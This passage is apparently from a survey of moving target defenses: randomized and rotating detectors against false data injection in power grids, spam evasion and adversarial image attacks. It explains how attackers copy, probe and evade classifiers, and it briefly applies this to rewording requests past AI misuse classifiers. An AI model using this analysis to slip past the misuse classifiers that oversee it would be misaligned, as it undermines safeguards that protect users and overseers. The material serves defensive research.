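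Among attacks of a given size, the hardest to detect lies at the smallest principal angle. In the worst-case design, the defender assumes that the attacker will find this attack under any setting, and therefore chooses the reactances that make the smallest angle as large as possible.

On a grid with too few lines the smallest angle is always zero, so the researchers instead place the devices to leave as few undetectable directions as possible, require that a forgery at any single bus leave some residual, and then maximize the smallest nonzero angle. Single-bus forgeries are a natural choice for an attacker who doesn't know the new reactances. The requirement can't protect a bus that isn't on a loop of lines, such as bus 8.

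This design is itself a principal-angle method. The study compares it with a "max-rank" design, which minimizes the number of undetectable directions but otherwise changes the reactances at random. The results below are for random forgeries in a full alternating-current model, with a false positive rate of 5%.

| Size of forgery relative to noise | 14-bus, max-rank | 14-bus, worst-case design | 57-bus, max-rank | 57-bus, worst-case design |
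|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | 8.6% | 18.1% | 10.3% | 30.3% |
| 10 to 15 | 27.5% | 63.1% | 23.7% | 55.9% |
| 20 to 25 | 60.6% | 94.5% | 50.6% | 81.6% |

The worst-case design roughly doubled detection in many cases, but most small forgeries still got through. In a simpler model of the 14-bus grid, it caught more than 90% of medium-sized forgeries at every bus except bus 8. Without the single-bus requirement, the detector caught few forgeries at buses 7, 10, 11 and 13. The 14-bus results assume a device on every line. With devices on only seven lines, detection fell considerably, and the operator needed larger changes to make up for it.

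The design doesn't account for generation cost. Xiao and Weng later compared it with Lakshminarayana and Yau's cost-benefit design on a 118-bus grid. The worst-case design caught 93.8% of forgeries and added $8,900 an hour to generation costs, while the cost-benefit design caught 95.7% and added $5,300. The forgeries were again random, so the comparison gives an idea of what worst-case protection costs but doesn't test how much it helps against an attacker who looks for the weakest point.

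### Fooling a neural-network detector

*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* uses a neural network, trained on genuine and forged readings, alongside the residual test. The network can catch forgeries that leave the residual unchanged, presumably because readings that are consistent with each other may still describe an unusual state of the grid.

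To disguise a forgery a = Hc that the network would catch, the attacker adds a second term δ = Hd and looks for the smallest d that makes the network classify the result as honest. Since δ is also in the column space of H, the disguised readings still pass the residual test. The attacker uses the network's weights to find the small adjustment that most reduces the "attack" score, applies it, and repeats this hundreds of times.

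This assumes that the attacker knows every weight in the network, which is much more than a user probing a misuse classifier normally knows. To hide a larger forgery, the attacker also had to change it more or make it weaker.

The researchers tried four conventional ways of hardening a single network, including training on disguised forgeries. None helped; an attacker who could rework the forgery against the hardened network succeeded every time.

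### A pool of detectors

The researchers therefore replaced the single network with a pool of ten, a method they adapted from image classifiers. They built it as follows:

1. Train a base network on 5,000 honest sets of readings and 5,000 forged ones.
2. Make ten copies and shift each weight in each copy at random by up to 10%.
3. Retrain each copy on its own data, with forgeries of a different typical size, to restore its accuracy and make the copies differ.
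4. Retrain some of the copies on disguised forgeries as well.

All ten networks classify every set of readings, and the majority vote determines the verdict. The operator replaces the whole pool from time to time. This is closer to rotation, with ten models in place of one. It is not a randomized classifier, because the same readings always get the same verdict until the next replacement.

The pool works only if a disguise that fools one network fails on most of the others. The researchers tested this by measuring what share of the forgeries that fooled one network also fooled another. That share fell as they added networks to the pool. On the 14-bus grid, a pool with six networks trained on disguised forgeries caught 94.2% of the attacks, and training more than six that way helped little.

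However, the researchers built every test attack against the original base network, not against the ten copies or their combined vote. The 94.2% is therefore the rate at which attacks built for an old model fail against its replacements. The four hardened networks scored zero against a stronger attacker who knew the current model, so the two results aren't comparable. An attacker who obtained the current pool could search for a disguise that fools a majority of its networks. The researchers' defense is to replace the pool before an attacker learns it, but they didn't measure how long an attacker would need to learn it.

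### Combining the pool with reactance changes

The operator can also change the reactances and retrain the base network for the new grid before making the copies. An attacker who knows only the old grid and network is then wrong about both. The researchers compared several combinations on the 14-bus grid. The angles below have the same labeling problem as Lakshminarayana and Yau's, but they still indicate the size of the change.

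| Defense | Angle (radians) | Disguised forgeries caught | Preparation time | Increase in generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool only, six networks trained on disguised forgeries | – | 94.2% | 3,832 s | 0 |
| Reactance change with residual test only | 0.4 | over 99% | 0 s | 1.6% |
| Reactance change with one retrained network | 0.4 | over 99% | 19 s | 1.6% |
| Reactance change with pool, none trained on disguised forgeries | 0.35 | over 99% | 1,092 s | 0.96% |
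| Reactance change with pool, one trained on disguised forgeries | 0.15 | over 99% | 1,551 s | 0.1% |

A large reactance change gives enough protection without a neural network, but it is expensive. At a smaller angle of 0.15 radians, the residual test alone caught only 9% of the disguised forgeries. Adding the pool raised detection above 99%, so the operator could get the same protection with a sixteenth of the extra generation cost and about 26 minutes of computing.

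### False alarms and retraining

When the operator changes the reactances, a neural network's false positive rate may shift, unlike the residual test's. The retrained networks might classify some genuine readings as forged, and each new pool of networks might misclassify different ones.

*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* reports no separate false positive rate for the pool, only a combined accuracy on honest readings and undisguised forgeries, which was above 99% on grids of 14, 30 and 118 buses. If half of the test readings were honest, 99% accuracy would allow a false positive rate of up to 2%. The honest share may have been lower. The residual test accepts nearly all honest readings, yet with a small reactance change its combined accuracy on the 30-bus grid was only 21.4%, which suggests that honest readings made up about a fifth of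 the test set. In that case, the false positive rate could be as high as 5%.

These are upper limits, and the real rate could be far lower. But an operator who checked the grid every ten seconds would get seven false alarms an hour at a rate of 2%, compared with one every five or six hours at the 0.05% that Lakshminarayana and Yau used for the residual test. An operator would need to measure the rate on honest readings alone before deploying each new pool.

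Retraining takes longer on larger grids. On the 118-bus grid in the full alternating-current model, training ten networks took 4,711 seconds, and each network trained on disguised forgeries added 934 seconds. The pool that took 26 minutes to prepare on the small grid would therefore take about 94 minutes, too long for hourly changes if a single machine trained the networks one after another. The operator can plan the next setting and train its pool while the current setting is in use, and several machines could share the work. Once trained, the pool takes about a tenth of a millisecond to check a set of readings.

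### Attackers who relearn the grid

Xiao and Weng tested an attacker who keeps learning as the operator changes the grid's reactances. In their simulation of a 118-bus grid, the attacker records readings across these changes while demand varies by about 2%. The attacker then trains an autoencoder, a neural network that learns the typical patterns in its data by compressing and reconstructing them, and uses it to forge readings that resemble genuine ones.

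Detection fell as the attacker collected more readings, whichever defense the operator used. It fell fastest under the cost-benefit design, which tends to repeat its settings. Xiao and Weng's generative model offers up to five candidate settings at a time. Detection fell more slowly when the operator always took the best candidate, and it stayed highest when the operator picked one at random, although a random pick sometimes has a worse balance of detection and cost. Xiao and Weng leave open how well the defense would work against an attacker who learns to recognize repeated settings.

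Other grid research from 2026 provides less evidence about adaptation. *Quantum-Assisted D-FACTS Scheduling for Moving Target Defense under Switching Limits* tests its schedules on the same attack sequences it used to choose them, so its results don't show how the schedules would perform against new attacks.

Haider, Mali and colleagues (2026), in *ROAM*, tested an attacker who responds to the defender's moves, but their defense shuffles the sensors' identities rather than changing the reactances. The control center restores the correct order using a shared secret, or by predicting each reading and matching it to the closest one received. An attacker who tries to change one sensor's reading may change another's instead, which makes the readings inconsistent. Every three seconds, a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) decides how many sensors to shuffle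 and which ones.

The attacker in this study is a second such program. It can see the state of the grid and how much the defender has just shuffled, but not the new order. The researchers trained the two programs against each other in turn. At the end, fewer than 2.6% of the attacks reached their intended sensors undetected. The study excludes an attacker who can work out the full order within one reporting interval of 17 to 33 milliseconds. The researchers also found that if the secret leaks and the defender shuffles only a few sensors, more attacks can succeed than with no shuffling, because restoring the order can put the false data back where the attacker wanted it.

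### Tests outside simulation

All the results described here for reactance changes come from simulations. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* lists trials on real, large-scale grids as future work, along with practical problems such as communication delays and outlying data.

The closest approach to a field trial is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which real equipment runs against a simulated grid. Haider and colleagues tested their sensor shuffling this way, with a simulated 118-bus grid and 19 sensors. A shuffle took less than 18 milliseconds on average, and each one left the defender blind for about 0.08 seconds, or 2.6% of the three-second cycle. *Moving Target Defense Routing for SDN-enabled Smart Grid* describes a similar testbed for a defense that changes message routes in the grid's communication network to protect it from attacks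 that flood it with traffic. These tests can establish that the equipment makes the changes quickly enough, but they provide no evidence about how D-FACTS devices would withstand frequent changes on a working grid or how real attackers would respond.

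## Spam filters: choosing at random between two classifiers

A spammer can open an account with an email provider, send test messages to it and see which ones reach the inbox. Spam filters therefore faced adaptive attackers long before misuse classifiers did. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2004) suggested that designers might conceal their techniques or replace their filters faster. Later researchers tried randomized classifiers, which pick one of several filters at random for each message.

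### One filter for each set of features

Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (*Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, 2012) divide the features of an email (measurable properties, such as how often each word appears) into random subsets. They train one filter on each subset and alternate between the filters at random. An attacker who learns to imitate legitimate mail in one subset may still send mail that looks like spam in another.

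The researchers tested the method on 1,000 legitimate emails and 1,000 spam messages, after compressing the frequencies of more than 250,000 words into 20 combined features. One filter used all 20 features, while each of two alternating filters used ten drawn at random, so the two could share some. The researchers computed one attack against the single filter and another against the alternating pair. Each attack shifted the features to cause as many errors as possible, with a penalty for large shifts because a spam message that changes too much no longer sells anything.

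| Filter | Accuracy on ordinary mail | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One filter with 20 features | 98.4% | 66.1% |
| Two alternating filters with ten features each | 96.2% | 86.8% |

Alternating cut the error rate under attack from 33.9% to 13.2% but more than doubled the error rate on ordinary mail, from 1.6% to 3.8%. At these rates, it reduces total errors only if attackers have altered more than about a tenth of the mail. The error rates count both missed spam and blocked legitimate mail, so they don't show how much of the increase on ordinary mail came from blocking legitimate messages.

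The researchers call this test preliminary. They don't report how a single ten-feature filter, or one that averages the two scores, would do under attack, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing at random.

The defender also has to decide how often to use each filter. In *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense*, Colbaugh, Glass and Zage (2013) model an attacker who adapts gradually and can't see which filter is active. They prove that switching uniformly at random is the best schedule if the attacker adapts well or if all the filters are equally good, and nearly the best when these conditions hold only roughly. Real attackers seem to adapt sensibly. The researchers tracked the five most important features in each of six long-running collections of spam, phishing and malware, and in 28 of the 30 cases the malicious examples had moved toward values typical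 of harmless ones.

### What an attacker can learn about a randomized filter

Vorobeychik and Li dropped the condition that the filters be equally good. They build on their result that an attacker can copy any single filter a defender can learn. The proof assumes that the defender has an algorithm that finds nearly the best rule in some family of rules, given a reasonable number of labeled messages. The attacker collects messages, labels them with the filter's verdicts, and runs the same algorithm. The attacker's task is easier than the defender's because the filter is itself a rule in the family and matches its own verdicts perfectly, while there may be no rule in the family that separates all spam from all legitimate mail. With enough data, the algorithm gets as close to the filter as the attacker likes.

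Randomizing makes a perfect copy impossible. Suppose the defender uses filter 1 with probability p and filter 2 with probability 1 − p, and let the disagreement rate Δ be the share of messages on which the two give different verdicts. If they agree on a message, the attacker can predict the verdict with certainty. If they disagree, the attacker's best guess is the verdict of the filter that runs more often, and that guess is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). Over all messages, the attacker's error is therefore

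Δ · min(p, 1 − p).

It reaches its maximum, Δ/2, when the defender uses the filters equally often. The formula is exact only for two filters. With three or more, the attacker can guess the majority verdict, which may predict the system better than a copy of any one filter.

Accurate filters can't disagree very often. A message either is spam or isn't, so when two filters disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If their error rates are ε₁ and ε₂, and both are wrong on a share m of messages, then

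Δ = ε₁ + ε₂ − 2m,

which is at most ε₁ + ε₂. Two filters with error rates of 1% disagree on at most 2% of messages, so an attacker who tries to predict the system's verdicts is wrong at most 1% of the time.

Even that 1% doesn't show that the attacker lacks useful information, because the errors come from the random choice itself, and someone with perfect copies of both filters would make them too. An attacker can also test whether a message passes both filters by sending it repeatedly. If one of two equally likely filters blocks the message, it has less than a 1% chance of getting through seven times in a row, so a message that does so very probably passes both. Vorobeychik and Li leave open how hard it would be to find a message that both filters misclassify.

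### Trading accuracy for secrecy

When one filter is better than the other, choosing between them at random sends some mail to the worse one. Suppose filter 1 has an error rate of 3%, filter 2 has an error rate of 1%, and they disagree on 3% of messages.

| Share of mail sent to the weaker filter | Average error on ordinary mail | Attacker's error in predicting verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
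| 25% | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 75% | 2.5% | 0.75% |
| 100% | 3.0% | 0% |

Splitting the mail evenly between the two filters doubles the error rate on ordinary mail, from 1% to 2%, and raises the attacker's error from zero to 1.5%. Sending more than half of the mail to the weaker filter makes both figures worse for the defender.

Vorobeychik and Li give the attacker's error a weight β and the defender's own error a weight 1 − β. The defender should then randomize evenly if

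Δβ > (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂),

and otherwise use only the better filter. In the example, the defender should randomize if β is above 0.4. One might expect the best share to move gradually from half toward zero as the better filter's advantage grows. But between zero and one half, each additional message sent to the weaker filter costs the same accuracy and adds the same secrecy. If the exchange is worthwhile for the first message, it is worthwhile all the way to an even split.

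### Targeted and indiscriminate attacks

A spammer only needs to get messages through, not to predict verdicts in general. Vorobeychik and Li distinguish targeted attacks, such as an email written to deceive one employee, from indiscriminate ones, such as bulk spam.

In a targeted attack, the attacker writes a message that evades one of the filters. If the defender happens to use that filter, the message gets through. If the defender uses the other one, the model assumes that it gets through with probability 1 − Δ. An attack on filter 1 therefore succeeds with probability

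p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ) = 1 − (1 − p)Δ,

and an attack on filter 2 succeeds with probability 1 − pΔ. The attacker will aim at whichever filter runs more often, so the defender does best to use both equally, which holds the success rate to 1 − Δ/2. The filters' individual accuracies don't affect this choice, because the model assumes that the attacker can always find a message that a given filter misclassifies.

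If two filters each have an error rate of 1%, they disagree on at most 2% of ordinary messages (Δ ≤ 2%), so a targeted attack still succeeds at least 99% of the time. To bring the success rate down to 90%, the filters would have to disagree on 20% of ordinary messages, which would require an average error rate of at least 10%. In this model, a targeted attack's failure rate can't exceed the randomized filter's error rate on ordinary mail. The researchers point out that more accurate filters therefore give worse protection after an attack, but they don't recommend deploying inaccurate ones.

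An indiscriminate attack changes a broad class of messages, for example through a new spam template. In the simplest version of the model, the attack causes errors on a share f of all messages whichever filter is running, and the filters make their usual errors on the rest. The total error is

f + (1 − f)(pε₁ + (1 − p)ε₂).

The defender can reduce only the second term, and using the better filter alone minimizes it. If f is 20% and the filters have error rates of 3% and 1%, the better filter alone gives a total error of 20.8%, while choosing each filter half the time gives 21.6%.

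Randomizing can still help if it draws the attacker toward a filter that is much harder to manipulate, but in this version it never helps if the attacker picks the filter that will cause the most damage. In a more detailed version, the attacker can partly tell which messages the filter classifies correctly. That strengthens the case for randomizing, but using the better filter alone is usually still best.

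Someone who rewords one dangerous request until a misuse classifier allows it is making a targeted attack in this sense. The theory would therefore imply that a defender should randomize between two accurate misuse classifiers, but that doing so would hardly reduce the number of successful attacks.

### The Enron emails

Vorobeychik and Li checked the copying results on emails from the energy company Enron. They trained a spam filter, recorded its verdicts on a sample and gave these to a simulated attacker, who used the same learning algorithm to copy the filter. They tried two algorithms that were common in spam filtering. Naive Bayes adds up the evidence from each word separately, and the support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. The attacker could copy both kinds of filter, as the theory predicts. The pattern was stronger for the support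 vector machine because it is the more effective algorithm, which also helps the attacker.

The researchers then split the features into two non-overlapping sets, trained a filter on each, and chose between the filters at random with equal probability. This made the attacker's copy noticeably less accurate when the defender had trained on few messages. The advantage faded as the training set grew, because both filters became more accurate and so disagreed less often.

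So a company with plenty of training data would get the least secrecy from this method. But the experiment measured only how well the attacker could predict the verdicts, not whether spam written to evade one filter would also pass the other.

### Disagreement on ordinary mail and on attack mail

The 99% success rate depends directly on an assumption, which the researchers state in a footnote, that the two filters disagree about attack messages as often as about ordinary ones. They say this makes no difference to their analysis. That holds for the conclusion that choosing each filter with equal probability is best, as long as attacks transfer equally well in both directions, but not for the success rate.

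This assumption is doubtful. One filter might read the text of each message and the other the headers that record where it came from. Ordinary spam tends to have both suspicious text and suspicious headers, so the filters would agree on nearly all of it. A spammer who rewrote only the text would evade the first filter, but the second would still block every message. The filters could therefore disagree on 1% of ordinary mail but on almost all of the attack mail.

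Measurements on images of handwritten digits support this doubt. In *A Moving Target Defense against Adversarial Machine Learning*, Roy, Chhabra and colleagues (2019) trained a support vector machine, a logistic regression model (which adds up weighted features) and a neural network. The models' accuracies were 91.6%, 89.8% and 98.9%, respectively. For each model, they altered 100 images to fool it and then tried those images on the other two.

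Two of these models can disagree on at most a share of images equal to the sum of their error rates. If they disagreed on altered images only as often as on ordinary ones, attacks would transfer at least as often as the third column of this table shows.

| Attack built against | Tried on | Success if the assumption held | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Logistic regression | at least 81% | 12% |
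| Logistic regression | Support vector machine | at least 81% | 93% |
| Support vector machine | Neural network | at least 90% | 0.6% |
| Neural network | Support vector machine | at least 90% | 42% |
| Logistic regression | Neural network | at least 89% | 86% |
| Neural network | Logistic regression | at least 89% | 28% |

The paper defines transferability as the share of a model's accuracy that survives an attack. However, it lists a value of 1.0 for every attack on its own target, which makes sense only if the values are success rates, so the table presents them as such.

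In four of the six cases, attacks transferred far less often than the assumption implies. The transfer rate between two models also differed greatly by direction, whereas Δ is the same in both directions. The attack methods probably explain some of this difference, because the researchers used a different one for each model and some may alter the images more than others. None of the attacks was designed to fool two models at once, which would have been a harder test for the defender. Still, disagreement on ordinary inputs predicted transfer poorly here, and a defender would need to measure disagreement on attacked inputs instead.

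Uneven transfer also changes the best mix. If a defender chose between the support vector machine and the neural network with equal probability, the attacker would target the neural network. The attack would always succeed when the neural network was running and 42% of the time otherwise, or 71% of the time overall. The defender could lower this to about 63% by using the support vector machine 63% of the time, at which point attacks on either classifier would succeed equally often. That is much lower than the 95% or more expected for an even mix under the assumption. But the error rate on ordinary digits would rise from 1.1%, with the neural network alone, to about 5.7%.

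Roy and colleagues also work out the best mix of three classifiers when every switch carries a penalty. They assume that an attack reduces its intended target's accuracy to zero. In their simulations, switching preserved accuracy of up to about 50% when attacks transferred poorly and the penalty was small, and each additional classifier helped less than the last. When attacks transfer equally well among all three and the penalty is small, the defender should often use the most accurate classifier least, because the attacker gains most by defeating it. If the penalty is larger than the accuracy any alternative would keep under attack, the defender should stay with the current classifier.

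### When a mixture beats every single classifier

Randomizing helps most if the change an attacker must make to an input to fool one classifier is incompatible with the change needed to fool the other. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Half of all inputs belong to class A and are at position 0 on a line. The other half belong to class B and are split evenly between −1 and +1. An attacker can move any input by up to one unit. Classifier 1 assigns only the inputs near −1 to class B, and classifier 2 assigns only those near +1 to class B.

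Each classifier is wrong on a quarter of the ordinary inputs and, under attack, on all of them. If the defender picks between them with equal probability, the error on ordinary inputs is still a quarter, but the error under attack falls to three quarters. The improvement comes entirely from class A. Moving an input in this class to the left fools only classifier 1, and moving it to the right fools only classifier 2, so either attack works half the time. Before the attack, the two classifiers agree on every input in class A, so the defender could not have predicted the benefit by measuring how often they disagree on this class.

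The same reasoning gives a general condition for two classifiers. Divide the inputs into those on which the attacker can fool only classifier 1 (a share a₁), those on which the attacker can fool only classifier 2 (a₂), those on which the attacker can fool either one but needs a different alteration for each (c), and those on which a single alteration fools both (d). The error under attack is then

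- a₁ + c + d for classifier 1,
- a₂ + c + d for classifier 2,
- (a₁ + a₂ + c)/2 + d for an even mixture.

The mixture beats both classifiers only if c is larger than the difference between a₁ and a₂. If every input on which both are vulnerable has a single alteration that fools both, then c is zero and the defender does at least as well with the more robust classifier alone.

In *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues prove a broader result about attackers who are penalized for altering inputs, for example by a limit on queries or a risk of detection. They score a classifier by its error under attack minus a penalty for the attacker's effort, and prove that for any single classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a lower worst-case score. They construct the mixture by finding the best attack on the original classifier,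 building a second classifier that responds as well as possible to that attack, and using the second one part of the time. The theorem doesn't establish how large the improvement will be.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The baseline was a classifier trained on attacked images to make it robust. The mixture used this classifier 80% of the time and a second one, trained on images that fooled the first, the other 20%. The attacker knew both classifiers and how often each one ran. Accuracy under attack rose from 42% to 55%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy under attack rose from 26% to 40% and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 58% to 56%.

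These figures date from 2020 and depend on how good the attack algorithms were. The attacks may have missed a single alteration that fools both classifiers, so a stronger attack could reduce or remove the gain. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy, and that better attacks have repeatedly broken earlier defenses.

The attacker can randomize too. In the example with the line, if the attacker always moved class A inputs to the right, the defender would eventually respond by using only classifier 1. The attacker removes that option by moving them left or right with equal probability. The two sides then reach a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing its randomized strategy alone. Meunier and colleagues prove that strategies arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium exist under fairly general conditions. They also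 show that when nobody is attacking, the best mixture is no more accurate than the best single classifier, so a defender who loses accuracy by mixing gains only security in return.

Spammers have long randomized their messages, for example by padding them with words from a dictionary. In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) build this into a game in which the defender chooses a probability distribution over filters and the attacker chooses one over alterations. One side's loss need not equal the other's gain. They tested the resulting classifiers on handwritten digits, spam and malicious PDF files. They report a better balance between detection and false alarms than earlier attack-resistant classifiers achieved, even against attacks the design had not anticipated.

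### Drawing the threshold at random

A defender who randomizes also has to decide which classifiers to include. In Lisý and colleagues' game, where an intruder guesses passwords, the defender can choose only among thresholds. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) let the defender use any classifier and prove that choosing at random among thresholds is enough.

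In their game, the defender sees a user's pattern of behavior v and decides whether to flag it. The user may be an attacker, who chooses v to gain a reward R(v), or an ordinary user, who follows known habits. The attacker keeps the reward even if the defender flags the behavior, but then also pays a penalty P. If D(v) is the probability that the defender flags v, the attacker's expected payoff is

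R(v) − P · D(v).

The defender loses whatever the attacker gains and also incurs a penalty for each false alarm. As in the password game, neither side can normally settle on a fixed choice, because the other would exploit it.

At equilibrium, every pattern that the attacker uses must have the same payoff, so the defender has to flag patterns with higher rewards more often. A random threshold on the reward does this. Suppose three patterns have rewards of 2, 4 and 7, and the penalty is 10. The attacker is indifferent between them if the defender flags them 0%, 20% and 50% of the time, because each then has an expected payoff of 2. The defender can achieve these rates by flagging the two most rewarding patterns 20% of the time, only the most rewarding one 30% of the time, and nothing the other 50% of the time.

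The result greatly simplifies the defender's problem, because 20 possible patterns allow more than a million classifiers but only 21 thresholds. The result also contrasts with ordinary machine learning, which draws the boundary where it best separates past examples, regardless of what an attacker could gain on either side.

An ordinary user's chance of being wrongly flagged depends on which pattern their behavior matches. In the example, the defender would flag a harmless user half the time if their behavior matched the pattern most rewarding to the attacker. Among the patterns that the defender sometimes flags, the attacker hides by using each one in proportion to how common it is among ordinary users. If the attacker used any one pattern more heavily, the defender would gain by always flagging it.

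The analysis assumes that the attacker keeps the reward after being detected. This fits a malicious phone app that earns money until the store removes it. Dritsoula and colleagues say that it doesn't fit an email filter that hides spam from the recipient, because the spammer then gains nothing from a flagged message. For the same reason, the analysis doesn't cover a misuse classifier that blocks a request before the model answers. It could apply to a company that reviews conversations afterwards and suspends accounts, since by then the attacker already has the answer.

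### Keeping some features hidden

All of these designs try to make evasion harder. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, argue that the defender should also plan for attacks that succeed. They cite earlier work finding that drawing filters from a widely varied set makes them harder to copy, with little loss of accuracy. But they object that randomized filters still reveal too much. An attacker who wants a message to pass whichever filter is running has to imitate legitimate mail in every feature that any of the filters uses. Once the attacker does this, the spam looks just like legitimate mail, and the defender is left with no way to detect the attack or retrain the filter.

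They propose hiding the importance of some useful features by leaving them out of the deployed filter and holding them in reserve. This makes the filter simpler and easier to evade, but probing it doesn't reveal everything that distinguishes legitimate mail from spam. Suppose a provider knows that spam often links to newly registered websites but leaves this out of the deployed filter. Spammers who learn to evade the filter by adjusting their wording would have no reason to change their links. If accepted mail suddenly contained many more links to new websites, the provider could infer that someone was evading the filter and use those links to find examples for retraining.

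The hidden features give the defender a second measurement that the attacker hasn't learned to forge, somewhat as redundant meters do on a power grid. They also burden ordinary users less than a randomized filter does, because a legitimate message with an unusual link only adds to a count and doesn't go to the spam folder. But the deployed filter loses any accuracy the hidden features would have added.

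This approach lets the first successful messages through, which is tolerable for spam because one advertisement in an inbox does little harm. A misuse classifier may have to block even a single harmful answer, so a warning after the fact would be much less useful.

The method also depends on keeping secret which features the defender holds back. An attacker who learned or guessed them could imitate legitimate mail in those features as well, and the provider would then see no change in the accepted mail. Sethi and colleagues themselves cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works.

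## Image classifiers: replacing the model and randomizing its answers

Spam researchers mostly studied small mixtures of two or three filters, with no plan for replacing them. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers working on image classifiers built larger systems that generate new models automatically and retire the old ones. An attacker takes a picture that the classifier labels correctly and makes small changes, often too slight for a person to notice, until the label is wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly after such an attack.

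*Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) was an early proposal for a randomized classifier made of neural networks. A set of these networks working together stopped nearly every attack when attackers could change each image only slightly. It protected less well against larger changes, and the paper notes that no classifier can resist an attacker who may change an image without limit.

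### How Morphence builds and retires a pool

Amich and Eshete (2021) designed Morphence to counter attackers who probe a fixed model until an attack works and then keep using it. Morphence builds a pool of models, ten in most of the tests, using the same basic method as the later pool of grid detectors. It copies one accurate base model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and retrains each copy on its own version of the training images, for example shifted or rotated, until the copy is nearly as accurate as the base model. If a copy doesn't recover its accuracy, the system starts it again with less noise. It then trains some of the copies further on attacked images. These copies resist attacks better but make more mistakes on ordinary images.

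Every model in Morphence's pool classifies each image, and the system returns the most confident model's answer. Amich and Eshete rejected voting, which the grid detectors use, because the hardened models are less reliable on ordinary images. They rejected random choice because it might pick an unsuitable model. They wanted the ordinary models to be the most confident about ordinary images, and the hardened ones about attacked images.

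As with the grid detectors, the same input always gets the same answer until the next pool takes over. Amich and Eshete expect a patient attacker to work out which model answers which queries, so the system retires the whole pool after a set number of queries and switches to one prepared in advance. Amich and Eshete also considered refusing to answer suspicious users, but judged that this would turn away too many legitimate users.

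### How soon a pool can expire

A smaller query budget gives the attacker less time with each pool, but the defender must have the next pool ready. Let T be the time it takes to build a pool, t the time it takes to answer one query, and K the number of spare pools. The spares last long enough if the query budget Q satisfies

K · Q · t > T.

Suppose a pool takes an hour to build and each answer takes 10 milliseconds. With one spare pool, the query budget must be at least 360,000. With five spares it can be as low as 72,000, but only temporarily, because each pool would then last 12 minutes and the system would use up five in the time it took to build one. As the stock shrinks, K falls and the formula requires a larger budget. In the long run, the defender can't retire pools faster than it builds them.

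The formula also assumes that the system answers one query at a time. A busy service answers many at once, so it would receive far more than 360,000 queries in the hour it needs to build a pool. An attacker may need only a tiny part of that total, since NIST reports that many label-only attacks take fewer than 1,000 queries. The defender could build several pools at once, but would need more computing power.

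Amich and Eshete built five pools before their published tests began and retired each one after 1,000 queries, so they never had to build a pool while the system was running. They describe renewing a pool as "relatively expensive" because each new pool requires retraining ten models and training several of them again on adversarial images.

### Accuracy with and without an attack

*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) changed how the system assigns images to models. A separate detector measures how far each image lies from the training images. The system sends unusual images to the hardened models and the rest to the ordinary ones, then returns the prediction of the most confident model in that group.

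The defender sets the detector's threshold using a sample of ordinary images. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, an image counts as unusual if it lies farther from the training data than 95% of that sample. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for pools of ten models, nine of them hardened.

| Attack | Undefended model | Single hardened model | Morphence | Morphence-2.0, 95th percentile | Morphence-2.0, 90th percentile |
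|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 75.4% | 82.7% | 83.3% | 79.4% |
| FGSM (one large step) | 20.0% | 36.6% | 38.8% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| PGD (many small steps) | 10.1% | 14.5% | 10.3% | 28.2% | 52.0% |
| C&W (smallest change that works) | 1.3% | 1.3% | 40.9% | 45.1% | 44.7% |
| SPSA (uses only the system's answers) | 39.0% | 59.1% | 62.8% | 70.1% | 75.1% |

For FGSM, PGD and C&W, the attacker had full access to the base model but not to the pool. These rows therefore measure how well attacks on an old model transfer to its replacements, whereas the single models apparently faced attacks built directly against them. Morphence leads by almost 40 points under C&W mainly because C&W attacks fit one model closely and transfer badly. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a pool of four unhardened models raised accuracy under C&W from zero to about 91%, but under FGSM, which transfers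 well, only from 10% to about 18%.

SPSA is a fairer test of rotation because the attacker queries the deployed pool. Against SPSA, the first version of Morphence was 3.7 points better than a single hardened model that never changes. Amich and Eshete also tested an attacker who queries the system, trains a copy of it and builds attacks against the copy. Morphence's lead was then 0.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the attack and the number of hardened models. The first Morphence was therefore only slightly more robust than the single hardened model against attackers who learned from the deployed system. Its advantage for ordinary users was larger. It labeled 82.7% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 75.4% for the single hardened model.

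That advantage depends on sending each image to the right kind of model. The first version sent almost all PGD images to ordinary models, and its accuracy under PGD was no better than with no defense. At the 95th percentile, the new detector sent 44% of PGD images and 8% of ordinary images to the hardened models. At the 90th percentile, it sent all the PGD images to the hardened models. Accuracy under PGD rose from 28% to 52%, but the system made 390 more mistakes for every 10,000 ordinary images. On MNIST, the detector separated the two kinds of image perfectly at either setting, and accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at 99.6%.

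### Reusing an attack on the next pool

To test how much renewing the pool helps by itself, Amich and Eshete ran SPSA against the first pool, kept the altered images that fooled it and tried them on the four later pools. On MNIST, about 87% of these images no longer worked. On CIFAR-10, only about 21% failed, so an attacker could reuse most of them.

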